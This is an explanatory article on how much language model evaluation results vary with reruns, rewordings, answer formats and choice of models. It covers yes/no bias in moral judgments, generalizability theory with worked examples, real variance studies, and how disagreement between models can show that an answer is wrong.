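Even at a temperature of 0, rounding differences on the server can change which of two nearly tied tokens a model picks. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these differences barely change token probabilities near 0 or 1 but have a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Answers are therefore most likely to change on questions where no option has a probability near 1.

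*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that gpt-4o-mini, by then an old model, gave different outputs about a quarter of the time at temperature 0. Software that fixes the order of calculations can prevent this, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%. Customers of a commercial API usually can't install such software.

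Perfect repeatability would also hide how strongly a model favors its answer. At temperature 0, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 51% would answer yes every time, and so would a model that gives it 99%. Running each model several times at its normal temperature would show the difference.

### The same question in other words

Rewording a question can change a model's answer more than rerunning it does. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of facts such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked whether one person was in front of another. They then rewrote some facts in reverse ("Bob is behind Amy"), shuffled the list and asked again. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning gave the same answer 93.7% of the time when the identical prompt was repeated, but only 85.7% of the time across the two versions. For GPT-4.1,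 the figures were 96.4% and 87.9%. Both models changed their answers more than twice as often between versions as between repeats.

The choice of words changed which model did better. On the original questions, which used "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1 answered 93.1% correctly and Qwen3.5-27B 81.4%. When Jiang and Zhai described the same arrangements with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1 fell to 70.9% and Qwen rose to 86.2%. GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the left/right questions, although "yes" was correct for only half.

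On lists of up to 1,024 people, more reasoning raised how often GPT-5.4 gave matching answers to the two wordings, from 79% without reasoning to 99% at high effort. On lists of 2,048 people, agreement at high effort was only 67%.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made changes to standard benchmarks that left the correct answers the same. The most harmful kind of paraphrase cost Claude Opus 4.5 an average of 0.38 percentage points of accuracy and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning 5.66, so paraphrasing alone could move the gap between them by about five points. Small errors such as typos and odd spacing cost 6.49 and 9.32 points. Among six open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), a single type of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. That figure counts any change of order, even between models with close scores. Romanou and colleagues also ran each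 prompt only once, so some of the apparent sensitivity to wording may be ordinary variation between runs. (Generalizability theory provides a way to separate the two.)

### What a yes is made of

When a question has a right answer, researchers can see whether a change of wording has caused a mistake. Moral questions have no answer key, so it is harder to tell whether a model's answer reflects its stance or the form of the question. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these two influences.

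The study covers ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, which differ mainly in how much the models reason. It includes 1.35 million calls from June to August 2026, all at temperature 1. The models judged 20 established moral dilemmas on subjects such as redistribution and assisted dying. In each dilemma, one option causes harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other keeps to the rule. The main results use 18 dilemmas, leaving out two about a vet because some models refused to answer them.

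A model with a settled view should reverse its answer when the question reverses. If it answers yes to "Do you approve of reporting your friend?", it should answer no when "approve" becomes "oppose". Huang's basic measure compares how often a model endorses the greater-good course under the two forms:

contrast = p(endorses, when "yes" endorses) − p(endorses, when "no" endorses)

The contrast is 0 for a consistent model, +1 for one that always answers yes and −1 for one that always answers no. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off scored −0.91, so it nearly always answered no, whether the question asked if it approved or opposed.

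The cause isn't obvious from this figure, because "no" is three things at once: a word, the second option on the page, and a rejection of what the question proposes. To separate word from position, Huang also printed the options in the opposite order. A pull towards a word stays the same when the order changes, but a pull towards a place on the page reverses:

word pull = (contrast with yes first + contrast with no first) / 2

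position pull = (contrast with yes first − contrast with no first) / 2

For Sonnet 4.5, the contrast was −0.91 with "yes" first and about −0.5 with "no" first. These values give a word pull of −0.70, towards "no", and a position pull of −0.21, towards the option listed last.

In a yes/no question, the word "yes" always means accepting what is proposed, so a preference for the word cannot be distinguished from a preference for the verdict. To separate them, Huang replaced the words with letters, telling the model, for example, to answer A for yes and B for no. Huang used eight versions of each question, covering every combination of the two verbs, the two ways of assigning the letters and the two printed orders. The affirmative verdict is the greater-good answer in half of the versions, is labelled A in half and comes first in half. A model guided only by its stance would therefore give the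 affirmative verdict in exactly half of its answers, and any excess is a pull towards the verdict itself.

Sonnet 4.5 had almost no such pull (+0.04). This suggests that real ambivalence about the dilemmas was not the reason it rejected both approval and opposition, since an ambivalent model should have kept rejecting both when letters replaced the words. Sonnet's figures rest on incomplete data, because many of its replies were not in the required form. Only 43% of the planned sets of yes/no questions had a readable answer to every version, and the letter test covered only 11 dilemmas.

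GPT-5.6-Luna showed the opposite pattern. Without reasoning, its yes/no contrast was only −0.08, so it would pass a test that just reversed the question. But with letters, its verdict pull was +0.42, meaning it gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time. The pull also appeared when Huang replaced the letters with numbers or plus and minus signs.

Huang describes this pull as hidden beneath the small contrast, but the pull may depend on the answer format. In the yes/no questions, an affirmative verdict and the word "yes" are the same answer, and Luna gave it about half the time. Either a bias against the word "yes" roughly cancels Luna's pull towards the affirmative verdict, or the pull arises only when a label stands for the verdict. The results with the Chinese words for yes and no as labels favour the second explanation, because Luna's pull towards the affirmative verdict was +0.36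 and its pull towards the word for yes was close to zero.

In a follow-up test, Huang rewrote the whole question to propose the other course of action, instead of changing one verb. Luna's verdict pull fell from +0.42 to about +0.13, which is not clearly different from zero, and its word pull went from almost zero to −0.29, towards "no". The size of each pull therefore depends on how the researcher reverses the question, as well as on the model.

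Some response-form bias, a pull from the form of the question or answer, was widespread. All 23 configurations showed at least one pull whose 95% interval excluded zero, and 20 still did after correcting for the number of tests and requiring a minimum size. Reasoning often reduced the bias, but not always. Sonnet 4.5's contrast shrank from −0.91 to −0.22 with thinking on, and Luna's verdict pull fell to +0.22 at high effort. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had a contrast of only −0.04. But GPT-5.4-mini went from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort.

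### How one stance produces opposite answers

Huang summarises the effect of a pull in a formula. Let θ be a model's stance on a dilemma, from −1 (firmly for the rule) to +1 (firmly for the greater good), m the strength of the pull, and s how gradually the answers change as the stance does. The probability of endorsing the greater-good course under the two forms is:

p = logistic((θ ± m) / s), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

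The plus sign applies when the pull favours the greater-good answer, and the minus sign when it favours the other one.

Suppose three models have the same stance, θ = 0.1, and the same s, 0.2. Model A is biased toward "yes" (m = 0.4), B has no bias (m = 0), and C is biased equally strongly toward "no" (m = −0.4). A's probability of endorsing the greater good is logistic(0.5 / 0.2) = logistic(2.5), or 92%, when "yes" is the answer that endorses it, and logistic(−0.3 / 0.2) = logistic(−1.5), or 18%, when "no" is.

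| Model | Endorses, when "yes" endorses | Endorses, when "no" endorses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (m = 0.4) | 92% | 18% | 55% |
| B (m = 0) | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| C (m = −0.4) | 18% | 92% | 55% |

Asking whether the models approve would make A appear to favour the greater good by 30 points more than B, while asking whether they oppose would make A appear to favour it by 44 points less. Averaging the two forms gives 55% for A and 62% for B. The remaining 7-point gap is also an artefact. The logistic curve flattens near its ends, so the pull raises A's probability less under one form than it lowers it under the other.

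Rerunning the same question is not enough to establish that two models disagree, as A and C illustrate. On the approve question, one run of A and one run of C differ 77% of the time, while two runs of the same model differ only 14% of the time for A and 30% for C. But A's answer to the approve question also conflicts with its own answer to the oppose question 77% of the time, so A differs from C no more than it differs from itself when the wording changes.

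The same pull has little effect when the stance is strong. At θ = 0.9, A endorses the greater good more than 99% of the time under one form and 92% under the other. Researchers looking for disagreement tend to choose contested questions, where models are more likely to be near a tie and the form has the most influence.

Models can also differ in s alone. Huang's estimates of s range from 0.03 to 0.95. With a stance of 0.1 and no pull, a model at the low end would endorse the greater good 97% of the time and one at the high end 53%, even though both have the same slight leaning towards it.

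### Measuring a stance without a yes or no

A researcher can check whether the answer format affects the measured stance by using other formats and comparing the results. Huang asked models to rate how acceptable each of two courses of action was, using 12 combinations of scale, wording and direction. The difference between the two courses' ratings gives θ, on an axis from −1 to +1. Estimates of θ varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across equivalent forms, depending on the configuration. The yes/no contrast reached −0.91.

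Even this smaller variation came mostly from wording. In the median configuration, differences between repeated runs accounted for 9.8% of it, and differences between forms accounted for the rest. In 40% of cases, repeating an identical rating question produced the same rating every time, even at temperature 1.

Huang also asked models to state a decision in their own words, and had a second model classify it as favouring the greater good, favouring the rule or not committing to either. Two judge models from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. Huang correlated each configuration's free-text decisions with its ratings across the dilemmas, and the median correlation was 0.87.

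A correlation of 0.87 means that the two methods put the dilemmas in much the same order. They could still disagree on where a model switches from one side to the other, because a constant difference between the methods doesn't affect the correlation. The methods have no rating scale or yes/no format in common, so neither is likely to explain a difference between models that appears with both methods. One such difference appeared on several dilemmas, where Gemini 3 Flash favoured the greater good in both its ratings and its free text, while most other models favoured the rule.

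The evidence covers only 18 to 20 dilemmas, all on one moral axis. The 1.35 million calls make the estimates for these dilemmas precise, but they can't show how the models would respond to questions on other topics, such as honesty or privacy. The models may also have seen the dilemmas in training, which could make their ratings more stable than on new cases.

These measurements can also become outdated while a model's name stays the same. Between June and August 2026, one measure of Sonnet 4.6's position pull roughly halved, from −0.18 to −0.09, while its yes/no contrast stayed at −0.27. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, also found a few clear failures of consistency when the charity put the same questions to chatbots every day for ten weeks. Researchers should therefore compare a model with itself on the same days they compare it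 with other models.

### Choices a model would not otherwise make

Some researchers object to forced choices altogether. In an ordinary conversation, a model might explain both sides of a dilemma or make its advice depend on facts it doesn't have. If a researcher allows only yes or no, the model will usually pick one, and two models may appear to disagree on a question where neither would otherwise have taken a position.

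Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their prompts and asked what the model would recommend instead. The models chose it in 19% of responses on escalation and 39% of those in the other areas. They chose it most often in arms control, where the only other options were to cooperate or not. There, 14 of 24 responses chose it, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

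Two experts then matched each of the 40 alternative proposals to the closest listed option. At least one expert chose the model's usual answer for 28 proposals, but both did for only 20. A forced answer is therefore often broadly similar to the model's own proposal, but it leaves out the proposal's conditions, which may be the most important part of the advice.

Huang's free-text results only partly address the objection, because the prompts required a decision. The example that Huang prints begins "You must decide." Both judges found a clear decision in 97.5% of the replies, which shows that models can commit to a course without a list of options, but not that they would do so without being told to decide.

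The stronger defence of forced choices is that many deployed systems impose them. A safety filter has to allow or block a message, and a model that grades another model's work may have to return a pass or a fail. The forced answer matters in these systems even if no stable opinion lies behind it, and a response-form bias can change what happens to a user. For example, a filter model asked whether a message is acceptable might block one that it would have allowed if asked whether the message was unacceptable. This is a good reason to test such a system in the exact format it uses, but it doesn't justify treating the verdicts as the advice the model would give in an open conversation.

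## Splitting the variance among questions, models, prompts and runs

Rerunning a prompt, rewording it and changing its answer format each reveal one source of variation. To find how much of the difference between models each source explains, a researcher has to vary several sources in one study and divide the total variance in scores among them. Generalizability theory is a method for doing this. Psychologists developed it for school tests and essay marking, where a student's score also depends on the task and the marker.

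Older test theory divided a score into a true score and a single error term. Generalizability theory splits that error into parts with different sources, as Robert Brennan explains in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (2003). Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser published the first article on the theory in 1963, according to Shavelson and Webb's *Generalizability Theory* (1981). The three published a book with Nanda in 1972. Recent studies of language models mostly cite Brennan's 2001 textbook.

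### How the theory divides a score

The researcher first chooses an object of measurement, which is what the scores are used to distinguish, such as students. Conditions that could have been different, such as the task or the marker, are called facets. The researcher also decides which conditions the result should cover. A teacher may care only about the five tasks in this year's exam, or may want to know how students would do on any task of that kind. Brennan calls the chosen range of conditions the universe of generalization.

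A generalizability study, or G study, collects scores under varied conditions and estimates a variance component for each facet and combination of facets. A decision study, or D study, then uses those components to predict how reliable another design would be.

Brennan describes a Californian science assessment in which three raters scored each student on five tasks. The raters hardly differed, but students who did well on one task often did badly on another. The student-by-task variance component was 0.493, compared with 0.298 for students overall. Ten tasks with one rater each would therefore give a reliability of 0.80 from 10 scores per student, compared with 0.70 from 15 scores for five tasks with three raters each.

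A small example with language models shows where the components come from. Suppose that model A scores three items 2, 4 and 6, and model B scores them 5, 7 and 6. B is 3 points more generous on the first two items and no more generous on the third. The item-by-model interaction is what remains of each score after removing the averages:

interaction = score − item average − model average + overall average

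The remainder for A on the first item is 2 − 3.5 − 4 + 5 = −0.5. Across the three items, the remainders are −0.5, −0.5 and 1 for A, and 0.5, 0.5 and −1 for B. Their squares add up to 3, and dividing by (3 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 2 gives an interaction variance of 1.5.

The models' averages, 4 and 6, have a variance of 2. Some of this variance would be expected from differences on particular items, even if neither model were more generous overall. That part is 1.5 divided by the three items, or 0.5, which leaves a model component of 1.5. For the item averages, the correction is 1.5 divided by the two models, or 0.75, which reduces their variance from 1.75 to an item component of 1.

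With only one score per model and item, the interaction of 1.5 also contains any variation between runs. Separating the two requires repeated runs, and separating both from the effect of wording requires several prompts. In the fullest common design, every model answers every item under every prompt, several times. The runs are nested within each combination of item, prompt and model, because the third run of one model has no connection with the third run of another. Each score is then a sum:

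X = μ + v(i) + v(p) + v(m) + v(ip) + v(im) + v(pm) + v(ipm) + v(r)

Here μ is the overall average, and each v is the departure from it due to an item (i), a prompt (p), a model (m), a combination of these, or a run (r). The theory treats the departures as uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance. The run variance, σ²(r), also includes any other unexplained variance.

Suppose that the researcher wants to score the items, and averages over n(p) prompts, n(m) models and n(r) runs. Two kinds of error can affect these averages. Relative error changes the order of the items:

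σ²(δ) = σ²(ip)/n(p) + σ²(im)/n(m) + σ²(ipm)/(n(p)n(m)) + σ²(r)/(n(p)n(m)n(r))

Absolute error also includes whatever raises or lowers all the scores together:

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(p)/n(p) + σ²(m)/n(m) + σ²(pm)/(n(p)n(m))

Each kind of error has its own coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1:

generalizability coefficient: G = σ²(i) / (σ²(i) + σ²(δ))

dependability coefficient: Φ = σ²(i) / (σ²(i) + σ²(Δ))

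G is the right coefficient for ranking items, because a constant difference in strictness doesn't change their order. Φ is the right one for comparing items with a fixed threshold, such as a pass mark.

### A worked example with artificial data

In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) applies this design to the marking of short texts. Kishore generated artificial data from known variances to show how the method works, so the results are not evidence about any real model. The items are 120 imaginary requests from English learners to a professor for more time. Three models score each request from 0 to 5, using four wordings of one scoring guide and five runs of each combination, which makes 7,200 scores.

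| Component | Variance | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 1.089 | Some requests score higher with every model and prompt |
| Prompt | 0.053 | A wording raises or lowers all scores |
| Model | 0.077 | A model is stricter or more generous throughout |
| Item × prompt | 0.052 | A wording changes the scores of particular items for all models |
| Item × model | 0.154 | A model scores particular items differently, whatever the wording |
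| Prompt × model | 0.009 | A wording makes one model stricter on all items |
| Item × prompt × model | 0.072 | A model scores an item differently only under one wording |
| Run (residual) | 0.108 | The same configuration gives a different score when run again |

A researcher who ran one configuration five times would find it very consistent. Across the 12 configurations, the median Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.93. But G for a single score from one configuration was only 0.74.

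Both figures are correct because they use different definitions of error. The five runs share a model and a prompt, so any peculiarity of that model or wording recurs in every run and looks like a property of the item. The signal then includes four components, 1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 = 1.367, and only the 0.108 between runs is error, so the coefficient is 1.367 / 1.475 = 0.93. If the result should also hold for other models and prompts, only the item component is signal, and the coefficient is 1.089 / 1.475 = 0.74. Φ is lower, at 0.67, because its error term also includes differences in strictness.

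The formulas show how to spend additional calls:

| Prompts × models × runs | Calls per item | G | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

More runs reduce only the last term of the error, so even an unlimited number of runs of one configuration would leave G at 1.089 / 1.367 = 0.80. Three models with one run each give a higher G, because averaging over models reduces the item-by-model interaction, the largest source of error, and each new model also adds a run. In other data, if runs varied a great deal and models hardly at all, repeating the same configuration would be the cheaper choice.

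### When disagreement is the object

Kishore wants to measure the texts, so differences between models count as error. A study of disagreement measures those differences instead. The theory allows this because, as Brennan notes, any facet can serve as the object of measurement. The variance components stay the same, but their roles change.

The model component (0.077) now measures differences in strictness between models that rank the items in the same order but use different parts of the scale. The item-by-model interaction (0.154) measures substantive disagreement, meaning differences about particular items that persist across wordings. The item component, previously the signal, drops out because it raises or lowers all the models' scores together. The item-by-prompt component also drops out if all the models receive the same wording.

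Most comparisons of models use one prompt and one run. The interaction that such a study observes is the sum of three components:

0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108 = 0.334

Only 0.154 / 0.334 = 46% of it would remain if the researcher reworded the questions and asked them again. Strictness is more stable in these data. The model component estimated from a single prompt would be 0.077 + 0.009 = 0.086, and 90% of that would remain.

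The same numbers can describe a typical gap in points. When two models score the same item with the same prompt, the average squared difference between their scores is twice the sum of every component that involves the model or the run:

2 × (0.077 + 0.154 + 0.009 + 0.072 + 0.108) = 0.84

The typical gap is the square root of the squared difference, or 0.92 points on the six-point scale. Averaging over enough wordings and runs to remove the temporary part would reduce the squared difference to 2 × (0.077 + 0.154) = 0.46 and the typical gap to 0.68 points. Differences in strictness would account for a third of the remaining squared difference.

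For the interaction, the share that survives depends on the design:

share = σ²(im) / (σ²(im) + σ²(ipm)/n(p) + σ²(r)/(n(p)n(r)))

Four runs of one prompt raise the share from 46% to 61%. One run of each of four differently worded prompts takes the same number of calls and raises it to 77%. Adding models doesn't change the share, because each new model adds its own variation between prompts and runs. In this example, it is therefore better to add models first when scoring the texts, and to add prompts when finding out where the models disagree.

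This works only if the wordings are equivalent. Kishore points out that a paraphrase that adds a criterion measures something different, and that near-identical paraphrases would hide the models' sensitivity to wording. The recommended procedure is to fix the scoring guide first, vary only features that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the descriptions, and have two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent.

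### Fixed and random models

The calculations so far treat the three models as a sample from a larger group, which makes the model facet random. If the researcher is interested only in those three models, the facet is fixed. In Kishore's design with four prompts, three models and one run, fixing the models raises the reliability of the scores, G, from 0.93 to 0.98, because part of the item-by-model interaction now counts as signal instead of error. The higher figure describes how reliably the scores reflect this panel's judgement, but it doesn't show that another panel would agree.

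Whether to treat models as fixed or as a sample from a population depends on the question. If the question is whether Claude Opus 5 is stricter than GPT-5.4, the models are fixed, and the answer is the difference between them with an interval around it. The answer is a variance across a population of models when the question is how much a user's answer would typically change after switching to another model.

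It is less obvious what that population contains. Kishore defines it as every model that a researcher would have accepted for the task. It could also be the models now on the market, but then someone has to decide whether to count each model once or in proportion to its number of users. Other options are all the models that one company might have produced by repeating its training with different random starts, or the models that will exist next year. These populations would probably have different variances. A panel of three versions of Claude is likely to show less disagreement than a panel with one model from each of three companies, and neither panel is a random sample of any population.

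Researchers have treated models as both random and fixed. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, treated seven models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as random raters of essays. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats models as fixed because people choose them deliberately and usually don't want to generalize to a population of them. Messing's standard error still includes a term for the spread between judge models, which Messing acknowledges makes the intervals too wide when the panel really is fixed.

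Brennan accepts that samples are almost never literally random but defends the assumption as a useful idealization. It seems reasonable for human raters recruited from a large pool, but less so for a handful of well-known language models. For most published comparisons, it is safer to treat the models as fixed and name them.

### What real studies have found

*Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) is one of the largest studies to divide variance between texts and models. It used transcripts of 1,946 calls from 2024 in which managers of large American companies answered analysts' questions. Seven inexpensive models, chosen in November 2025, scored the transcripts on 13 measures such as sentiment and political risk. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and all received the same prompt at temperature 0.

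On average, differences between the texts accounted for 34.4% of the variance in scores, differences in strictness between the models for 33.4%, and the item-by-model interaction together with noise for the remaining 32.2%. The texts' share varied widely between measures. It was 74% for sentiment but only 13% for the company's integrity.

Averaging the seven models gave a mean G of 0.84 but a mean Φ of 0.72. For uncertainty, the two coefficients were 0.90 and 0.65. An investor could therefore use the average to rank companies by how uncertain their managers sounded, but which companies exceeded a fixed cutoff would depend heavily on which models were in the panel.

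Each model scored each text once, with one wording, so the 32.2% can't be divided further. In Kishore's artificial data, 46% of the equivalent figure would have remained across new wordings and runs, but there is no reason to expect the same percentage here. The models are also fairly old. In September 2026, Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 of the calls with two newer models, GPT-5.6-terra and Gemini-3.8-flash. The rank correlation between the OpenAI and Google models' scores hardly changed for sentiment (from 0.91 to 0.92), but it rose from 0.68 to 0.73 for the clarity of managers' answers and from 0.37 to 0.61 for a measure that involved counting specific details.

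*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, by Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), has the repeated runs that the finance study lacks. Twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, suggested uses for a plastic bottle. Each model answered ten prompts 100 times, and software counted the ideas and scored their originality.

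| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model × prompt | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Runs of the same configuration | 10.56% | 33.70% |

A third of the variance in the number of ideas came from repeating the same request, so a single run of each model would be a poor basis for comparison. The shares for models and prompts are harder to interpret because the study used only one item, the plastic bottle. The model share therefore combines general differences in originality with any differences specific to bottles. The models might have ranked differently on a second object, but the study can't test this.

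The prompts weren't equivalent either. Some only reworded the task or added typing errors, but others gave the model a creative persona or told it to avoid generic ideas. The 36.43% is therefore mostly evidence that asking for originality can produce it, not a measure of sensitivity to wording.

The shares also depend on whether the researcher divides the variance of a single rating or of an average. Messing had three judge models decide whether replies to potentially harmful requests were safe. The replies came from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. Differences in strictness between the judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the average rating over all 141 items, and the item-by-judge interaction made up 16.7%. Averaging divides the interaction variance by 141, because departures on particular items tend to cancel, but it doesn't reduce the strictness variance.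 By Messing's formula, the interaction in a single rating would be about 54 times as large as the strictness component, so the judges differed much more over which replies were safe than over how many were.

Messing wanted to estimate the uncertainty of average scores correctly, and the variance shares suit that purpose. In the safety study and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors, which ignore the choice of judge and prompt, were 53 to 70% too small. Collecting more items doesn't solve this, because a strict judge will score the new items just as strictly.

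In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) treated models as the object of measurement and asked whether a ranking based on one overall safety score would hold on other tests. The study collected 60,112 scored answers from six models available in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered questions from four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that break a task into several model calls or add further steps.

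The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. (It covers five models, because Gemini had no valid results on one benchmark.) The model-by-benchmark interaction lowered it most, because a model could look relatively safe on one benchmark and relatively unsafe on another. This interaction made up 58.8% of the random variance in the average scores for each combination of model, scaffold and benchmark. It made up only 1.9% of the variation in individual answers from all six models, because most of that variation lies between questions within a benchmark. Variance shares from two studies are therefore comparable only if both refer to single answers or both refer to averages.

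### Comparing the noise with the gap between models

A variance share averages over all the models and items, so it can hide the fact that some models are much noisier than others. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, therefore calculated a ratio for each model on each question. They asked 12 models ten questions from an international survey of values, on subjects such as trust, national pride and abortion. For each model and question, they measured the standard deviation over ten random seeds (numbers that fix the outcome of the sampling) and over 30 wordings of the system prompt. They then divided the sum by the standard deviation between the models' average answers:

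noise-to-signal ratio = (σ(seed) + σ(prompt)) / σ(between models)

The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 model-question pairs with enough answers. The median was 1.14 for GPT-4o and 0.46 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nearly all the models were old or very small, and Claude was the only recent one. Claude's ratio is a lower limit because Nguyen and Ahmad ran the model at deterministic settings and so recorded no variation between seeds.

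The ratio is a strict test in some respects, because it adds the standard deviations of seeds and wordings, whereas independent sources of noise add as variances. If seeds and wordings each have a standard deviation of 0.6 and the models have one of 1, the ratio is 1.2, but the combined noise has a standard deviation of only √(0.6² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.85. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum as an upper limit.

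More importantly, the ratio describes the noise in a single answer. Averaging over 30 independent wordings reduces the noise from wording by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. The real reduction would be smaller if wordings with the same tone have similar effects, as they may, because the 30 wordings came in only three tones. So a ratio above 1 is a good reason not to trust a single answer, but averaging may still distinguish one model's position from another's.

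An average over models can also hide instability in one of them. The question on whether homosexuality is justifiable had one of the lowest median ratios, 0.57, because several models nearly always gave the highest score. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an answer different from its reference answer in 25 of 29 other wordings. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer this question, so it isn't included in the ratios.

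### Limits of the method

The number of models limits what a study can show about models in general. In Kishore's example, the estimate for the model component was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Three models provide only two independent differences, however many texts they score. Under the usual assumption of a normal distribution, even ten models would give an interval from about half to 3.3 times the estimate.

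The interval for the item-by-model interaction is much narrower, at 0.126 to 0.191, because 120 items contribute to it. But it is valid only if other models would differ from the panel in much the same way as these three differ from each other. If the three were unusually similar, adding items wouldn't reveal it.

Some published intervals leave out this uncertainty. Haase and colleagues report a model share of 40.94% for originality, with an interval of 40.25 to 41.60%. They resampled only the runs within each combination of model and prompt, so the interval shows how much the figure would change if the same 12 models answered the same ten prompts again. Gringras resampled the models, so that interval covers most of the possible range. Gringras's estimate also depended on the analysis. It was 0.58 without the benchmark on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and 0.37 with all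 six models and a method that tolerates missing results. Tripling the benchmarks to 12 and doubling the scaffolds to eight would raise the predicted coefficient only to 0.51.

The formulas also assume scores with equal steps, but many model comparisons use yes-or-no answers. Suppose that, on every item, model B is more inclined to say yes than model A by one unit on the logistic scale. If A says yes to an item 50% of the time, B does so 73% of the time, a gap of 23 points, but if A says yes 95% of the time, B does so 98% of the time, a gap of only 3. An analysis of the percentages would show an item-by-model interaction, although the models differ only in their general inclination to say yes.

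A logistic mixed model avoids this problem by estimating the components on the logistic scale. Messing compared the two approaches on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, scored as right or wrong. The share for the largest item component barely changed, from 72.2% to 71.4%, but the combined share for prompts rose from 2.7% to 6.1%. Ratings on a short scale can need an ordinal model for similar reasons, especially when many scores are at the top or bottom. Unordered answers, such as the names of novels, have no average, so the researcher has to model the probability of each answer.

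A high coefficient can also come from a bias that all the models share. Kishore built such a bias into artificial data by making the models, but not the simulated human raters, reward longer texts. Long texts then scored higher with every model and prompt, which increased the item component and made the scores look more reliable. The bias became visible only when Kishore compared the models' scores with the simulated human scores. The gap between them grew by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of text length.

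Something similar may happen with real models. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate the teaching in transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings resembled each other more than they resembled those of trained observers. Keeping only the ratings on which a group of models agreed unanimously often made the ratings a worse guide to which classes went on to learn more.

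The components also don't distinguish error from a difference in values. In Boustanifar and Mansouri's results, the same component contains disagreement with two quite different causes. For the counting measure, each model had to count the specific details in a transcript, such as names and dates, and divide by the number of words. The text accounted for only 4% of the variance, the lowest share of all. Much of the problem was that the models miscounted the words, with totals ranging from a tenth of the true figure to more than twice as high. Substituting the true word count raised the average correlation between models from 0.23 to 0.47, so a large part of this disagreement was error.

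The models disagreed over a call by the retailer Best Buy for another reason. They differed on whether import tariffs count as political risk, which the prompt had apparently left open. Managers on the call had discussed the effect of tariffs. OpenAI's model cited the tariffs and gave the call a political risk of 0.75, while Alibaba's Qwen mentioned the same discussion and gave it 0.

In the variance table, both cases appear as a model differing from the others on particular texts. Boustanifar and Mansouri could tell them apart only by checking the true word counts in one case and the models' written reasons in the other. They also tested whether the models disagreed because the calls were ambiguous. If so, financial analysts should have disagreed more after the calls that divided the models, but the researchers found no significant relationship.

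## Disagreement as a sign of error

Boustanifar and Mansouri could identify the miscounting as error because they knew the true word counts. Disagreement can also prove that some answer is wrong when nobody knows the right one. The argument has three premises:

1. The question has exactly one correct answer.
2. Both models answered that question.
3. Their answers differ.

When two models give different answers to a question with only one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. Their disagreement doesn't show which one, and both may be wrong. No such conclusion follows from agreement, because two models that agree on every item of a test could have any score, from zero to full marks, as Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*.

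### Testing the premises

A flawed answer key does not affect the argument, because none of its premises involves a key. But it can mislead a researcher who uses it to decide which model is wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, describes a question from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, for which the key gives B but gpt-4.1 and three Claude models all answered D. If one of them had answered B, a researcher using the key would have marked it as the only correct model, perhaps mistakenly. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) found such mistakes in cases where two models agreed with each other, but not with the human label, on whether a text contained hallucinations (unsupported claims). Human adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of these cases on one dataset and 87% on another.

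The first premise is slightly stronger than necessary, since the conclusion follows if the question has at most one correct answer. When a multiple-choice question leaves out the right answer, two models that choose different options are both wrong. The argument fails when a question has two right options, because models that disagree may both be right.

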